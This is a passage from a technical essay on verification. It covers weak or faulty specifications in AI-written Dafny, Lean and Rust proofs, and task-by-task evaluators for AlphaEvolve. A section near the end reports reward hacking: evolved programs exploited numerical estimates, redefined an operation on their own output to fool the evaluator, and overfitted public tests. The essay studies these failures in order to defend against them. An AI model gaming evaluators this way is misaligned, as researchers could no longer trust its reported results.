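The protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of mature systems without proofs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but as with CompCert, the bugs found were outside the proved parts.

One of the 11 bugs in the table's first row is a borderline case, because the code that crashed came from a proved function in Verdi. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another had to build a list of the requests the first had missed. The function that built the list called itself once for each entry and ran out of memory. The proof assumed unlimited memory, and under that assumption the function would have returned the right list.

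Networks sometimes deliver a message twice. IronFleet had code to ignore the second copy, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If a request adds $10 to an account, the altered program could add the $10 twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't understand the guarantee to include ignoring duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. By their definition the specification was complete, but a programmer who expected each request to take effect only once would have been misled.

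### Models that write the specification too

IronFleet's developers chose its specification carefully. Language models now often write the specification along with the program and the proof. Because a weaker specification is easier to satisfy, a model that writes weak specifications can score better on proofs even though those proofs guarantee less.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Verified but Vacuous*. Following a method from an earlier paper, they had Claude Opus 4.7 solve HumanEval tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, meaning no statement of what the output should be. Dafny had checked other things about these programs, such as that they finish, so "99.1% verified" would mislead a reader about how many had been proved to give the right output.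 The model wasn't cheating, since the example in its prompt had no postcondition either.

Researchers have tried several ways of judging specifications, and each can go wrong.

In *CLEVER* (2025), a model reads an English description of a task and writes a Lean specification. It must then prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, write the program, and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. Both proofs depend on the hidden specification being right. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit all 161 hidden specifications and judged 80 of them faulty. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted them all.

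A typical mistake, found in 15 problems, was to write "and" where the task needed "if". Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list if the list isn't empty. If the specification instead requires that the list isn't empty *and* that the result is its largest number, no program can satisfy it for an empty list, so it rejects every program. Other reference specifications were too weak. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 104 of the references, but 34 of those proofs, about a third, were for problems the audit excluded as unsound, nearly all because of a faulty reference.

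The equivalence test also has a loophole, because it counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either, whatever they require. Claude proved two such equivalences. The test can also reject a good specification. For 13 problems, the English description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference, often in how to treat unusual inputs.

**Testing the specification.** Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, introduced a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks. Its scoring program first tries to prove that a model's specification agrees with the reference. According to Sosso and colleagues, this is rarely conclusive, so the program falls back on tests with right and wrong outputs. To check the references, tests ran every line of the sample programs, and at least two people reviewed each task. Even so, Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that when the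 AI system Aristotle tried to prove that the sample programs met their specifications, it proved 160 of these claims and showed that 23 were false. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, says it had a counterexample for each of the 23. So about 12% of the tasks had a mistake in the program or the specification.

Tests can still catch many weak specifications with little effort. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), the tests that came with 110 Dafny programs exposed every specification defect the researchers knew of, including some in programs that had passed verification. For another Dafny benchmark, *AxDafny* (2026) instead used a language-model judge, which flagged 14 of the 250 specifications before release. The paper also reports attempts to verify programs that always return a constant or empty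 answer, none of which passed.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is weak, the paper's tool uses mutation testing to look for an altered program that still passes verification but gives a different output. To show that one is strong, it uses Dafny to try to prove, from the specification alone, that two runs on the same input must give the same output.

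One task in their collection asks how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification requires only that the answer is at least 0:

```dafny
ensures result >= 0
```

A program that always returns 0 satisfies the specification, even though the right answer is 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The benchmark that supplied this task had labelled the specification strong.

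Silva and colleagues found that 3,323 of 3,910 specifications, or 85%, were weak. Not all of these are mistakes, because some tasks have several right answers. A specification for finding any route between two towns, for example, should allow more than one. A strong specification can also be wrong. One that requires a list in decreasing order allows only one output, but that output is wrong if the user wanted increasing order. The ladder example isn't unusual, though, because 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong among the single-method tasks in that benchmark were weak.

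**Combining checks.** *VerusEval* applied three checks to specifications that models had written for Rust programs. The first looked for specifications that exclude nothing, the second tried sample inputs and outputs, and the third compared each specification with a reference. Only 42.3% of the programs that had passed verification got through all three without a warning. In one example, a function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The specification required the right length but not that the list came from the collection, so given the lists [1], [2] and [3], it allowed the answer [9]. The 42.3% figure probably underestimates the share of good specifications, since a warning can mean only that the prover failed to find a proof, and some of the references were faulty.

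Vempaty and colleagues ran hidden tests on Rust programs from their own system, which requires every part of a program to have a proof. On one benchmark, 11.5% of the fully proved programs failed the tests, and on another, 14.8% failed. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, though faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could explain some failures.

The scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly, especially where the model doesn't have to write the specification:

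| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Verina, proofs only | 4.9% (OpenAI's o3, one try) | 96.8% proved or disproved (Aristotle, December 2025) |
| CLEVER, whole task | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| VeriContest, whole task in Rust, LeetCode problems | 1.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, one try) | 7.8% (Vempaty and colleagues' system) |

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports a score of 100% on Verina for the company's own system. The false statements in the original benchmark can't be proved, so either the score counts disproofs or someone had already corrected the benchmark.

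The low CLEVER score reflects the reference specifications more than the models. When Sosso and colleagues let Claude prove its programs against its own specifications, it succeeded on 151 of the 157 solvable problems, counting only specifications that the agents judged to be a fair reading of the task. That figure relies on a model's judgment of its own specifications, although the researchers inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning reliable. The VeriContest systems had different numbers of attempts and chances to repair their work, so the VeriContest row doesn't measure progress precisely. *VeriBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of 884 tasks that start from Python programs, sharply lowers the score of a system that is weak at any stage, so good proofs can't make up for poor specifications.

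### Can people write the whole specification?

Supporters of formal verification argue that it reduces what people have to read, because when a machine checks the proof, a reviewer can read a short specification instead of a long program. Fonseca and colleagues note that a specification is often smaller and simpler than the code. In Verina, the typical specification has 4 lines and the typical program 9, and lean-zip's round-trip theorem states an important property of a whole library in a few lines. The argument becomes more persuasive as models write more code than anyone can review.

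Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* argues that formal specifications are rarely complete, and that real code is only as reliable as the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in saying so, but the failures in IronFleet and lean-zip support its claim. A full specification can be long. The longest in Verina has 62 lines, compared with 38 for the longest program. Some requirements are also ones nobody knows how to write formally, such as that a project's maintainers would be happy to merge a patch.

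Reading a specification instead of the program saves more work for some programs than for others. A sorting function may be 5 lines long or 500, but the same two conditions describe its result. A program that calculates income tax has to follow hundreds of rules, and a full specification would have to state them all, so checking the specification would be about as much work as checking the program.

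Even a short specification can be hard to review, because the reader has to notice what is missing. A reviewer can easily see that `result >= 0` is true of a number of rungs without noticing that the specification requires almost nothing else. Fonseca and colleagues admit that IronFleet's omission wasn't obvious to them at first. One of their remedies was a tool that deliberately breaks the program and checks whether it still passes. Silva and colleagues' tool works in much the same way. The reviewer can then look at a ladder program that always returns 0 and ask whether they would accept it, which is much easier than working out whether the specification is missing anything.

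The same disagreement matters for a more ambitious proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues made in 2024. Under this proposal, an AI system would come with a proof, or a similarly strong guarantee, that its behaviour is safe. This needs a specification of safety, a model of the world that the system acts in, and a verifier. The specification has to capture what people mean by safety, and the model has to fit the world. These two requirements correspond to the hardest of Kang and Kim's conditions. For a compression library, the model has to describe files and memory, and the Lean runtime bug shows that even this can go wrong. A system that gives medical advice or runs a business would need a model of how people respond to it, which is far harder to write and check.

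Kang and Kim are more hopeful about software used to confine an AI agent. They recommend designing it from the start so that people can prove it safe before deploying it. A specification for a sandbox can be much narrower than one for safe behaviour in general. It might require only that nothing inside can send data out except through listed channels. People would still have to confirm that the list matches the real machine, including what its package registry can do.

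## AlphaEvolve's evaluators, task by task

Each AlphaEvolve user writes an evaluator for the problem at hand, so we can't call AlphaEvolve's verification as a whole complete or partial. The evaluator may be an exact mathematical check, a measurement of running time or a simulation of past computing jobs. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues listed uses that included mathematical records, DNA sequencing, power grids, delivery routes and chip design, and a high score means something different in each.

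*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) calls the evaluator "immutable mathematics". The evaluator fixes the test cases, what counts as a valid answer and how it is scored. The evolved code affects only the search strategy, so changing it doesn't alter the meaning of the experiment, as changing the evaluator would.

### A validity check and a score

Most evaluators combine a validity check, which accepts or rejects a candidate as any verifier does, with a score that ranks the candidates that pass.

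Bérczi gives the example of fitting the largest possible equal circles into a square with sides of length 1. The evolved program outputs only the centres, so it can't report a radius that is too large. The evaluator measures the distance from each centre to the nearest side, and half the distance between the two closest centres. The score is the smallest of these numbers, which is the largest radius that fits. Two circles centred at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) score 0.25. Moving the centres to (0.29, 0.29) and (0.71, 0.71) raises the score to 0.29. Any distinct centres inside the square give a legal packing, though a poor choice gets a low score.

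Other evaluators combine validity and quality in a single score. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to pack small hexagons into the smallest possible larger one. The search minimized the size of the outer hexagon plus a penalty for overlaps. This lets the search start from an overlapping arrangement and improve it gradually. But if the penalty is too small, the search can improve its score by shrinking the outer hexagon and letting the small ones overlap slightly. Georgiev and colleagues chose a penalty large enough that no locally best arrangement would contain an overlap.

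A participant in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* faced a similar choice. The problem was to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in a higher-dimensional space) as possible. A score that only counted hyperplanes gave the search almost no guidance, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt could score the same. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would help, but the participant warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". One of AlphaEvolve's developers suggested a high penalty for each missed edge. Some users also counted violations separately so they could pick the best candidate with none.

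The table shows how the two parts differ across eight tasks. TPUs are Google's own chips for AI.

| Task | Validity check | Score | What acceptance establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 4×4 matrices | The method's coefficients match exactly | Number of multiplications | The method works for all matrices |
| Fit spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions | The points pass an exact distance test | Number of spheres | At least that many fit |
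| Find a polynomial that stays large on a circle | Every coefficient is 1 or −1 | Smallest size at sample points | The polynomial is large at those points |
| Build small sets with a line in every direction | The sets have those lines for the primes tried | Average size of the sets | The construction works for those primes |
| Assign jobs to data-centre machines | The scheduler offers only machines with enough room | Resources used in a simulation | The jobs fit, and the saving is an estimate |
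| Split up matrix products on a TPU | The changes can't affect the mathematical operation | Running time on sample inputs | The result is right, and the speed elsewhere is an estimate |
| Rewrite attention code for a GPU | The output matches the original's on random inputs | Running time | The two versions agree on the inputs tried |
| Simplify a TPU circuit | Engineers verify that the function is unchanged | Area and power | The circuit works, if the verification was thorough enough |

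### Checking a way to multiply matrices

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that uses seven. Methods like his multiply sums of entries from the first matrix by sums of entries from the second, then add and subtract the results to get the entries of the product.

Let the first matrix have entries a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁ and a₂₂, and the second b₁₁, b₁₂, b₂₁ and b₂₂. The top-right entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method gets it by adding two of its seven products:

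a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

When we multiply this out, −a₁₁b₂₂ and +a₁₁b₂₂ cancel, which leaves the right answer. A program can check this by computing the coefficient of each of the 16 products of an a with a b. In the top-right entry, two of the coefficients should be 1 and the other 14 should be 0. The answer has four entries, so the program checks 4 × 16 = 64 coefficients. For 4×4 matrices, there are 16 × 16 = 256 products and 16 entries, which makes 4,096 coefficients.

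The general condition is short. Suppose a method uses R multiplications. In multiplication number r, let uᵣ be the coefficient of some entry a of the first matrix, and vᵣ the coefficient of some entry b of the second. Let wᵣ be the coefficient with which the result goes into some entry c of the answer. Then the sum

u₁v₁w₁ + u₂v₂w₂ + … + u_R v_R w_R

must be 1 if the product ab belongs in c, and 0 if it doesn't. If this holds for every choice of a, b and c, the method and the true product are the same formula, so they agree for all matrices.

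A few tests are enough here because the method has a known form. Checking the coefficients gives the same information as running the method on matrices that contain a single 1 and are otherwise zero. There are 16 pairs of such 2×2 matrices and 256 pairs of 4×4 ones. An arbitrary program could pass these tests by treating such matrices as special cases, but a method in the form above can't, because it is only a table of coefficients. AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the table, and the evaluator checks the table that program finds.

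This argument only works if the coefficients are exact. The evolved programs search for them by gradually adjusting numbers, so they might produce 0.4999998 instead of 1/2. Novikov and colleagues therefore had the evaluator round every coefficient to the nearest multiple of 1/2. Computers store these multiples exactly, so arithmetic errors can't hide a mismatch. Rounding matters because a nearly correct method may have no correct version close to it. For some matrix products, approximate methods can get arbitrarily close to the right answer with fewer multiplications than any exact method needs.

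Rounding can also make an evaluator reject correct methods. When Novikov and colleagues wrote, the best known method for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×9 matrix took 104 multiplications, and its coefficients appear to be irrational. An evaluator that rounds coefficients to the nearest half would never accept it. AlphaEvolve's best method for that size took 108 multiplications, though rounding may not be the reason for the gap, because AlphaEvolve also often ran out of memory on the larger sizes.

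Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement on Strassen's method for such matrices in 56 years. The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, and is about 10% for 1,024×1,024 matrices. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve beat the best known method on 14, matched it on 38 and fell short on two.

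The check proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but it doesn't rule out 47. In 2025 nobody knew the minimum even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known method took 23 multiplications.

### An exact arrangement of spheres

The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In two dimensions, the spheres are circles and the kissing number is six, which you can check with seven identical coins. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593.

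Novikov and colleagues give a simple test for an arrangement of spheres around a central one. The test uses one point for each outer sphere, placed in that sphere's direction from the origin. The arrangement works if no point is farther from the origin than the two closest points are from each other. In a triangle formed by the origin and any two of the points, the side between the two points is then at least as long as the other sides, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees. Two spheres that touch the central one don't overlap if their directions are at least 60 degrees apart.

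AlphaEvolve's 593 points have whole-number coordinates, so the squared distance between any two is a whole number. A computer can check all 175,528 squared distances without rounding.

A set of points can pass this check without being the largest possible. In the plane, the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) pass because they are all at distance 1 from the origin and the closest pairs are about 1.41 apart. This proves that at least four circles fit. The maximum is six, but the six points would have to form a regular hexagon around the origin, and its corners can't all have whole-number coordinates, so a search that accepted only whole numbers would never find it. In 11 dimensions, Georgiev and colleagues give 868 as the best upper bound, so the true number could be far above 593.

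The evaluator that guided the search used a looser test. It placed the spheres in the proposed directions and added up how much they overlapped. A total of zero would mean a correct arrangement, but ordinary computer arithmetic seldom gives exactly zero, so Georgiev and colleagues looked for a total below about 10⁻²⁰. This partial check was enough to guide the search because they then used a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one, and an exact check followed.

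Novikov and colleagues published their mathematical constructions with code that verifies them. A reader can check the 593 points without trusting AlphaEvolve, the evolved program or the evaluator that scored it.

### Conditions tested at only some points

Many mathematical problems require something to hold at infinitely many points. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere, and the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. Consider

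f(x) = (x − 1/4)(x − 3/4)

Its value is 3/16 at 0 and 1, and 35/16 at 2, and it keeps rising in both directions. It is positive at every whole number, but it is −1/16 at 1/2.

A finer grid would catch this function but miss others. If the grid points are multiples of h, then (x − h/4)(x − 3h/4) is positive at all of them but negative at h/2. AlphaEvolve has exploited gaps of this kind.

Extra knowledge about the function, such as a proven limit on its slope, can close the gap. Suppose the slope is never steeper than L. No point is more than h/2 from the grid, so the function can't fall more than Lh/2 below its value at the nearest grid point. If its value at every grid point is greater than Lh/2, it is positive everywhere. Between 0 and 1, the slope of the example is never steeper than 1, so an evaluator that checked it at whole numbers would require values above 1/2. It would reject the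 example, whose value of 3/16 is too low.

Restricting the candidates can also make a finite check complete. Several problems in Georgiev and colleagues' collection concern how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. If the function is a staircase whose steps all have the same width, the graph of overlap against shift consists of straight segments that meet at multiples of that width. Each segment is highest and lowest at its ends, so checking the ends bounds the overlap at every shift in between, apart from errors in the arithmetic.

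Without such an argument, the errors of a grid check tend to favour the candidate. One problem was to find a polynomial with coefficients 1 and −1 whose smallest size on a certain circle is as large as possible. The evaluator sampled points on the circle. The smallest sampled value can be well above the true minimum but never below it, so the evaluator could only err by overrating a polynomial. Georgiev and colleagues sampled coarsely during the search for speed, then rechecked the finished polynomials with more points. In another problem, they compared a fast evaluator, which they call leaky, with a slower, more reliable one. The fast one used ordinary computer arithmetic, and the slower one used exact fractions.

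A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere that gives the right average for every polynomial up to a chosen degree. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set if its total error was below 10⁻⁸. For two of the degrees they tried, AlphaEvolve found sets that improved on the published records, including one of 198 points. These sets remain candidates, because an error below 10⁻⁸ doesn't prove that an exact design exists nearby. Georgiev and colleagues suggest a computer-assisted proof as the next step, which would confirm the result as the exact distance test did for the spheres.

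A formula can also look right because the sample is too small. In one problem, the goal was to find a set of about √p numbers, for a large prime p, whose members have few distinct sums and few distinct products. The known constructions give about N^(3/2) sums or products for a set of N numbers. AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better for primes near a billion. After analysing the construction, Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would disappear as p grew, so it was not evidence of a smaller exponent.

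Larger experiments would not have helped much, because the relevant formula contains the logarithm of the logarithm of N, which grows extremely slowly. For a prime near a billion, N is about 31,600 and the double logarithm is about 2.3. It doesn't reach twice that value until N has about 47 digits.

### Schedulers, chips and fast code

Engineering evaluators usually measure speed or savings, and the result depends on the measurement conditions. Novikov and colleagues handled correctness differently in each of their four engineering tasks.

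The first task was to choose machines for jobs in Google's data centres. A machine may run out of memory while much of its processor is idle, and then no further job can use the processor. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that ranks the available machines for each new job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's rank is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

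A machine where the job would take half the processor and half the memory scores −3. One where it would take 20% of the processor and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, so the scheduler ranks the first higher. The rule favours machines where a job would take similar shares of both.

This rule can't put a job on a machine that is too small, because it ranks only machines the scheduler has already found suitable. Novikov and colleagues call this correct by construction. The check is complete for whether the job fits, provided the rest of the scheduler works.

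No such guarantee covers the savings. The evaluator simulated each rule on records of past workloads, so a rule could score well by fitting those records without working as well on others. Novikov and colleagues tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the existing rule. Google then deployed it, and measurements across its data centres confirmed the simulator's results. Those measurements are the best evidence for the 0.7% saving, although a large change in the mix of jobs could still alter that figure.

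The second task was to speed up matrix multiplication in the training of Gemini, Google's language model. AlphaEvolve changed only how the program divides a large multiplication into smaller blocks, not the mathematical operation. The evaluator timed the program on real TPUs. Novikov and colleagues collected realistic input sizes from users, used half in the search and kept the other half for a final test of whether the speedup carried over to new sizes. The new method made the multiplication 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

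In the third task, AlphaEvolve could alter the calculation itself. It edited low-level code, already optimised by a compiler, for the attention step of a large language model. During the search, the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs, which is only a partial check. Before the result was reported, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The main part of the code ran 32% faster.

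The fourth task was to shrink an arithmetic circuit in a TPU without changing what it computes. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Other design software independently found the same simplification at a later stage. This is further evidence that the change was safe, but it also makes AlphaEvolve's contribution modest.

The experts in the third task had to examine only one program, however many the search had tried. It is often sensible to run a fast partial check on every candidate and a slower, stronger check on the best-scoring one. This works less well if the partial check is so weak that the search keeps improving programs that the stronger check will reject.

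Some systems need a check on every answer they give, as well as on the final program. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid, raising the share of its plans that satisfied the physical constraints from 14% to over 88%. But up to 12% of the plans still break a constraint, so an operator can't assume that the next one is safe.

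### Cheating in AlphaEvolve experiments

The "cheating phenomenon" that Georgiev and colleagues describe appeared in the first problem they tried. They wanted a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large for every shift between 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function on which the estimate was badly wrong, and the scores became impossibly high.

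In that problem, a theorem shows that the true score cannot exceed 0.411, so anyone who knows the theorem can recognise a higher score as false. On a problem with no known upper bound, a slightly inflated score could be mistaken for a discovery. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only staircase functions with steps of fixed width, which had worked well on related problems.

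Some set-ups also used cheap language models, whose unreliable answers created more loopholes. Like the numerical errors, these loopholes arise because the evaluator estimates something it can't determine exactly, and the search favors candidates whose scores are overestimated. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant of Goodhart's law predicts this pattern.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* gives evidence from more users. Over three months, 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose. The study describes reward hacking as a frequent failure pattern. One participant said that often, when they thought a run was going well, "it was cheating". The study draws on interviews, messages and logs but doesn't count the affected runs, so it doesn't show what share of experiments had the problem.

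AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but an evolved program can still tamper with the evaluation indirectly, because the evaluator has to run the program and inspect what it returns. One participant described a program that redefined a basic operation on its own output, so that the evaluator measured the wrong thing. This could defeat even a mathematically exact check. An evaluator is safer if it accepts only plain data, such as a list of numbers, and does its own measuring in a separate process.

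AlphaEvolve's interface had two safeguards. Users could try a new evaluator on a small scale before starting a run that might last for days. An AI critic reviewed the set-up for loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team had seen before. The critic caught many common loopholes, but new ones still emerged during the runs. Participants found these by looking at pictures of the constructions and watching how the scores rose, then restarted with a corrected evaluator.

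Bérczi worked in much the same way, with about ten runs for each of three problems. Several short runs were more useful than one long one, because each was a chance to improve the tests and close loopholes. The evaluators also randomly relabelled the objects in each test case several times and typically used the worst or nearly the worst result, so a program gained nothing from exploiting particular labels. Even so, the evaluators checked only finitely many cases, and Bérczi presents the results as conjectures rather than proofs.

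A program can also get a misleading score by fitting the test cases too closely, without exploiting any flaw in the evaluator. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Some of the tasks came from programming contests, which have public tests for contestants and private ones for the final ranking. The researchers took programs that had set new best scores on the public tests and ran them on the private ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their public gains did not carry over. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606. The comparison covered only 30 pairs of runs and problems, and the study did not include AlphaEvolve.

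Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *EPOCH*, argue that people too easily confuse a better benchmark score, a finite certificate and a theorem. Their search system, EPOCH, records what each result is supposed to show and which checks support it. When a search ends, the researchers freeze the program and run it on 32 new inputs that can't influence which program is chosen. EPOCH led its closest rival by 0.12 points during development but by only 0.04 on the new inputs. The two leads are not directly comparable because the first covers 12 tasks and the second covers seven. On one task, however, EPOCH's lead during development became a deficit on the new inputs.

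### From sample primes to a proof

Georgiev and colleagues' work on Kakeya sets shows how people can complete a partial check. The problem uses the numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and counting returns to 0 after p − 1, as on a clock. In three dimensions, each point has three such numbers as coordinates, so there are p³ points. A line starts at one point and repeats the same step until it returns, which takes p steps. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to make the set as small as possible. For p = 5, there are 125 points and 31 directions.

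AlphaEvolve's task was to write a program that builds a small Kakeya set for any prime. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes and averaged the relative sizes of the sets. A program could therefore score well without working for every prime.

One of the resulting constructions applies to all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The set has at most

(2p³ + 7p² − 1)/8

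points. For p = 5, this gives 53, and counting the points of the set directly also gives 53.

The formula and a proof came from Deep Think, a Google AI system that reasons in ordinary mathematical language. Georgiev and colleagues compared such formulas with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. Agreement gave them some confidence but not certainty. If someone had first proved that the size was a cubic polynomial in p, its values at four primes would have determined the formula.

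To be certain of the result, the researchers used AlphaProof to turn the argument into a formal Lean proof. As long as the Lean statement matches what they intended, the proof covers every prime of the right kind, whereas the earlier check covered only sample primes. They could formalize the proof because, though long, it was fairly elementary, and Lean's library already contained the mathematics it needed.

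In four dimensions the same approach broke down. AlphaEvolve found a construction, and Deep Think wrote a proof of its approximate size:

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16, plus an error of order p^(3/2)

The error comes from a connection to elliptic curves, whose numbers of points don't follow a simple polynomial. There was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof. Georgiev and colleagues had to check the proof by hand, as they did for a construction in five dimensions.

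The improvements are small. In all three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's sets match an earlier construction in the two largest terms and improve only the smaller ones.

In another problem, an incomplete search led to a human proof. The problem was to find which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true for every polynomial. AlphaEvolve searched for polynomials that break the inequality, each of which conclusively rules out some pairs. Georgiev and colleagues expected it to rule out every pair outside a certain region, but it didn't rule out some pairs just outside. They then rechecked their analysis and found that they had overlooked a condition on the polynomials. They proposed two new inequalities, and another mathematician, Tang, later proved both.
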